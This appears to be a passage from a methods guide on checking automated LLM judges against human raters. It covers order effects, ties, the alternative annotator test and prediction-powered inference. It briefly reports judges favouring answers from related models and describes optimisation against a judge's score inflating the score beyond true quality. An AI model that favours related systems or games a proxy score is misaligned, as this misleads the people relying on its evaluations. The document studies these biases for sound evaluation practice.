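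An automated judge can answer a repeated request consistently and still be swayed by the order of the texts, so repeating the request is a poor substitute for swapping the order. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested three models that return only choices or scores. One, Perplexity Decider, changed at most 0.08% of its choices when given an identical request again. But it changed 40% of its choices between humorous texts when a made-up claim about which text 80% of readers had preferred was reversed. The model also favoured the first position when judging humour and the second when judging helpfulness. Researchers should hide generator names and earlier votes from an automated judge, as they would from a person.

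### Ties and close pairs

The treatment of ties can change an agreement score more than the choice of judge does. Suppose people call 40 of 100 pairs a tie and choose a winner in the other 60. One judge never calls a tie and matches 48 of the 60 winners, and another always answers "tie":

| Rule | Judge that never calls a tie | Judge that always does |
|---|---|---|
| Count a tie as a third answer | 48% | 40% |
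| Leave out people's ties | 80% | 0% |
| Give half credit when only one side calls a tie | 68% | 70% |

Under the last rule, the useless judge wins. The makers should publish the full table of human and automated answers, including ties.

Automated judges call too few ties. In *PRIMEAPE*, people called a tie in 95% of judgments on safety and 72% on truthfulness. A baseline that always gave the most common human answer matched people 66% of the time, and only one of the 12 automated judges did better. Agrawal and Mamidi gave their models a "no preference" option, but none chose it on any of the 53 pairs where people's ratings of helpfulness balanced out.

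Combining judges does not solve this, because they share errors. On 8.9% of the *PRIMEAPE* comparisons, the five best judges all agreed with each other but not with the annotator. In more than half of these cases, the judges chose a winner where the annotator saw a tie. Each comparison had only one annotator, so some of these "errors" may be ordinary differences of opinion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that raters may find several answers reasonable, which a single correct label per item cannot record.

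Even without ties, agreement depends on how many pairs are close. Suppose a judge matches the majority on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of close ones. If 80% of the test pairs are easy, it scores 87%. If the makers use it to compare two similar versions of B, where only 20% of pairs are easy, it scores 63%. A test that keeps only pairs on which raters nearly all agreed, as *DreamSim*'s did, can't show this drop. In *TASTE*, designers split three to two on 47% of pairs. The makers should report agreement separately for easy and close pairs, and include pairs from successive versions of one generator.

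### Comparing the judge with another rater

The alternative annotator test checks whether a judge represents a group of people at least as well as one of its members does. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 choose B's heron, rater 3 chooses A's and the judge chooses B's. The researchers first leave out rater 3. The judge agrees with raters 1 and 2, while rater 3 agrees with neither, so the judge wins this item. When they leave out rater 1, the judge and rater 1 both agree with rater 2 but not with rater 3, which counts as a success for both.

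They repeat this for every item, then test whether the judge's success rate is higher than the rater's minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. After correcting for multiple tests, they count how many raters the judge beats. The judge passes if it beats at least half. To compare judges, they average each judge's success rate over the raters.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applied the test to choices between two descriptions, with three raters, 50 items and an ε of 0.15. The judge's average success rate was 0.897, compared with 0.885 for the raters, and the judge beat all three. With an allowance that large, a judge could also pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

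The test needs many judgments from each rater. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 raters judged ten pairs each, which was too little data to test the judge against any one of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for such studies. Software repeatedly draws three human answers per item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge passes if there is good evidence that disagreement rises by less than 10%. For example, if the human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so the alpha with the judge must be reliably above 0.34.

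Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 cases, and about 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, because in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had an alpha below 0.2, including one of images (0.12) and one of speech (0.01).

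Neither test checks whether the judge's errors favour one system. A judge that scores polished outputs too highly could pass both tests and still give B the wrong win rate.

### Combining a few human judgments with many automated ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to correct a large automated one. Suppose the judge gives B 60% on 5,000 pairs that nobody has checked. On another 400 pairs, it gives B 61% and people give B 56%. The judge is five points too generous on the checked pairs, so the corrected estimate is

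60% − (61% − 56%) = 55%.

The correction works even if the judge is biased, as long as the 400 pairs are drawn at random from the same population as the 5,000. It would fail if the makers checked only the easy pairs.

If Y is 1 when a person chooses B and f is 1 when the judge does, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(f)/5,000 + Var(Y − f)/400.

The human checks contribute most of the uncertainty. The second term depends on how often the judge and the person differ, and more automated judgments do nothing to reduce it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues that introduced the method, along with a 2024 refinement, PPI++. The refinement multiplies the automated part by a weight λ:

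human result + λ × (judge on unchecked pairs − judge on checked pairs).

With λ at 1, this is the simple correction. A weak judge gets a smaller λ, so it can do little harm. If all the judgments are independent, the 95% intervals for the example are:

| Judge matches a single vote | Simple correction | Weighted correction | Human judgments needed for the weighted precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ±6.3 points | ±4.8 points | 412 |
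| 70% | ±5.5 points | ±4.5 points | 464 |
| 80% | ±4.6 points | ±4.0 points | 592 |
| 90% | ±3.3 points | ±3.1 points | 978 |

When the judge matches only 70% of votes, the simple correction makes the estimate less precise than the ±4.9 points from the 400 human judgments alone. If the 5,000 automated judgments are given the best weight, they add as much information as 64 human ones. If people split 70 to 30 on most pairs, even a perfect judge could save no more than 64 human judgments. Savings are larger when people mostly agree and human judgments are expensive, as with long videos or legal documents.

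Researchers can instead estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and adjust the win rate it reports. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests estimators of both kinds on three pairs of Arena models, using human votes from a random 10% of the comparisons. Adjusting for error rates is risky when the judge is little better than chance, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

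### When to repeat the check

Researchers need to check an automated judge against people again when they switch to a new model, even a better one, as Seo's filter showed. They also need to do so when they change the judge's instructions. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three wordings of the instructions, and the same judge came first with all three in only four of 35 combinations of language and criterion.

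A judge can make different errors on new generators, particularly those related to it. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges preferred the related model's answers by 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of 12 pairings of a judge and a related model. Żatuchin found no clear preference for related models in the product, paper and film descriptions (1.9 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6). The bias evidently depends on the models and the task, so the makers would have to measure it for their own models and task. They would also need to check the judge on new kinds of prompt, since a judge that compares birds well may miss errors in written signs.

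Checking an automated judge against people matters most when developers have used its scores to train a generator or select outputs. Suppose a score is the sum of an image's true quality and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If developers generate 16 images and keep the one with the highest score, the score rises by 2.5 on average but the quality by only 1.25. The rest of the gain is error. Training a generator to raise the score can have the same effect, and a correction estimated before training would not account for it. Developers therefore need new human judgments of images from the trained generator.
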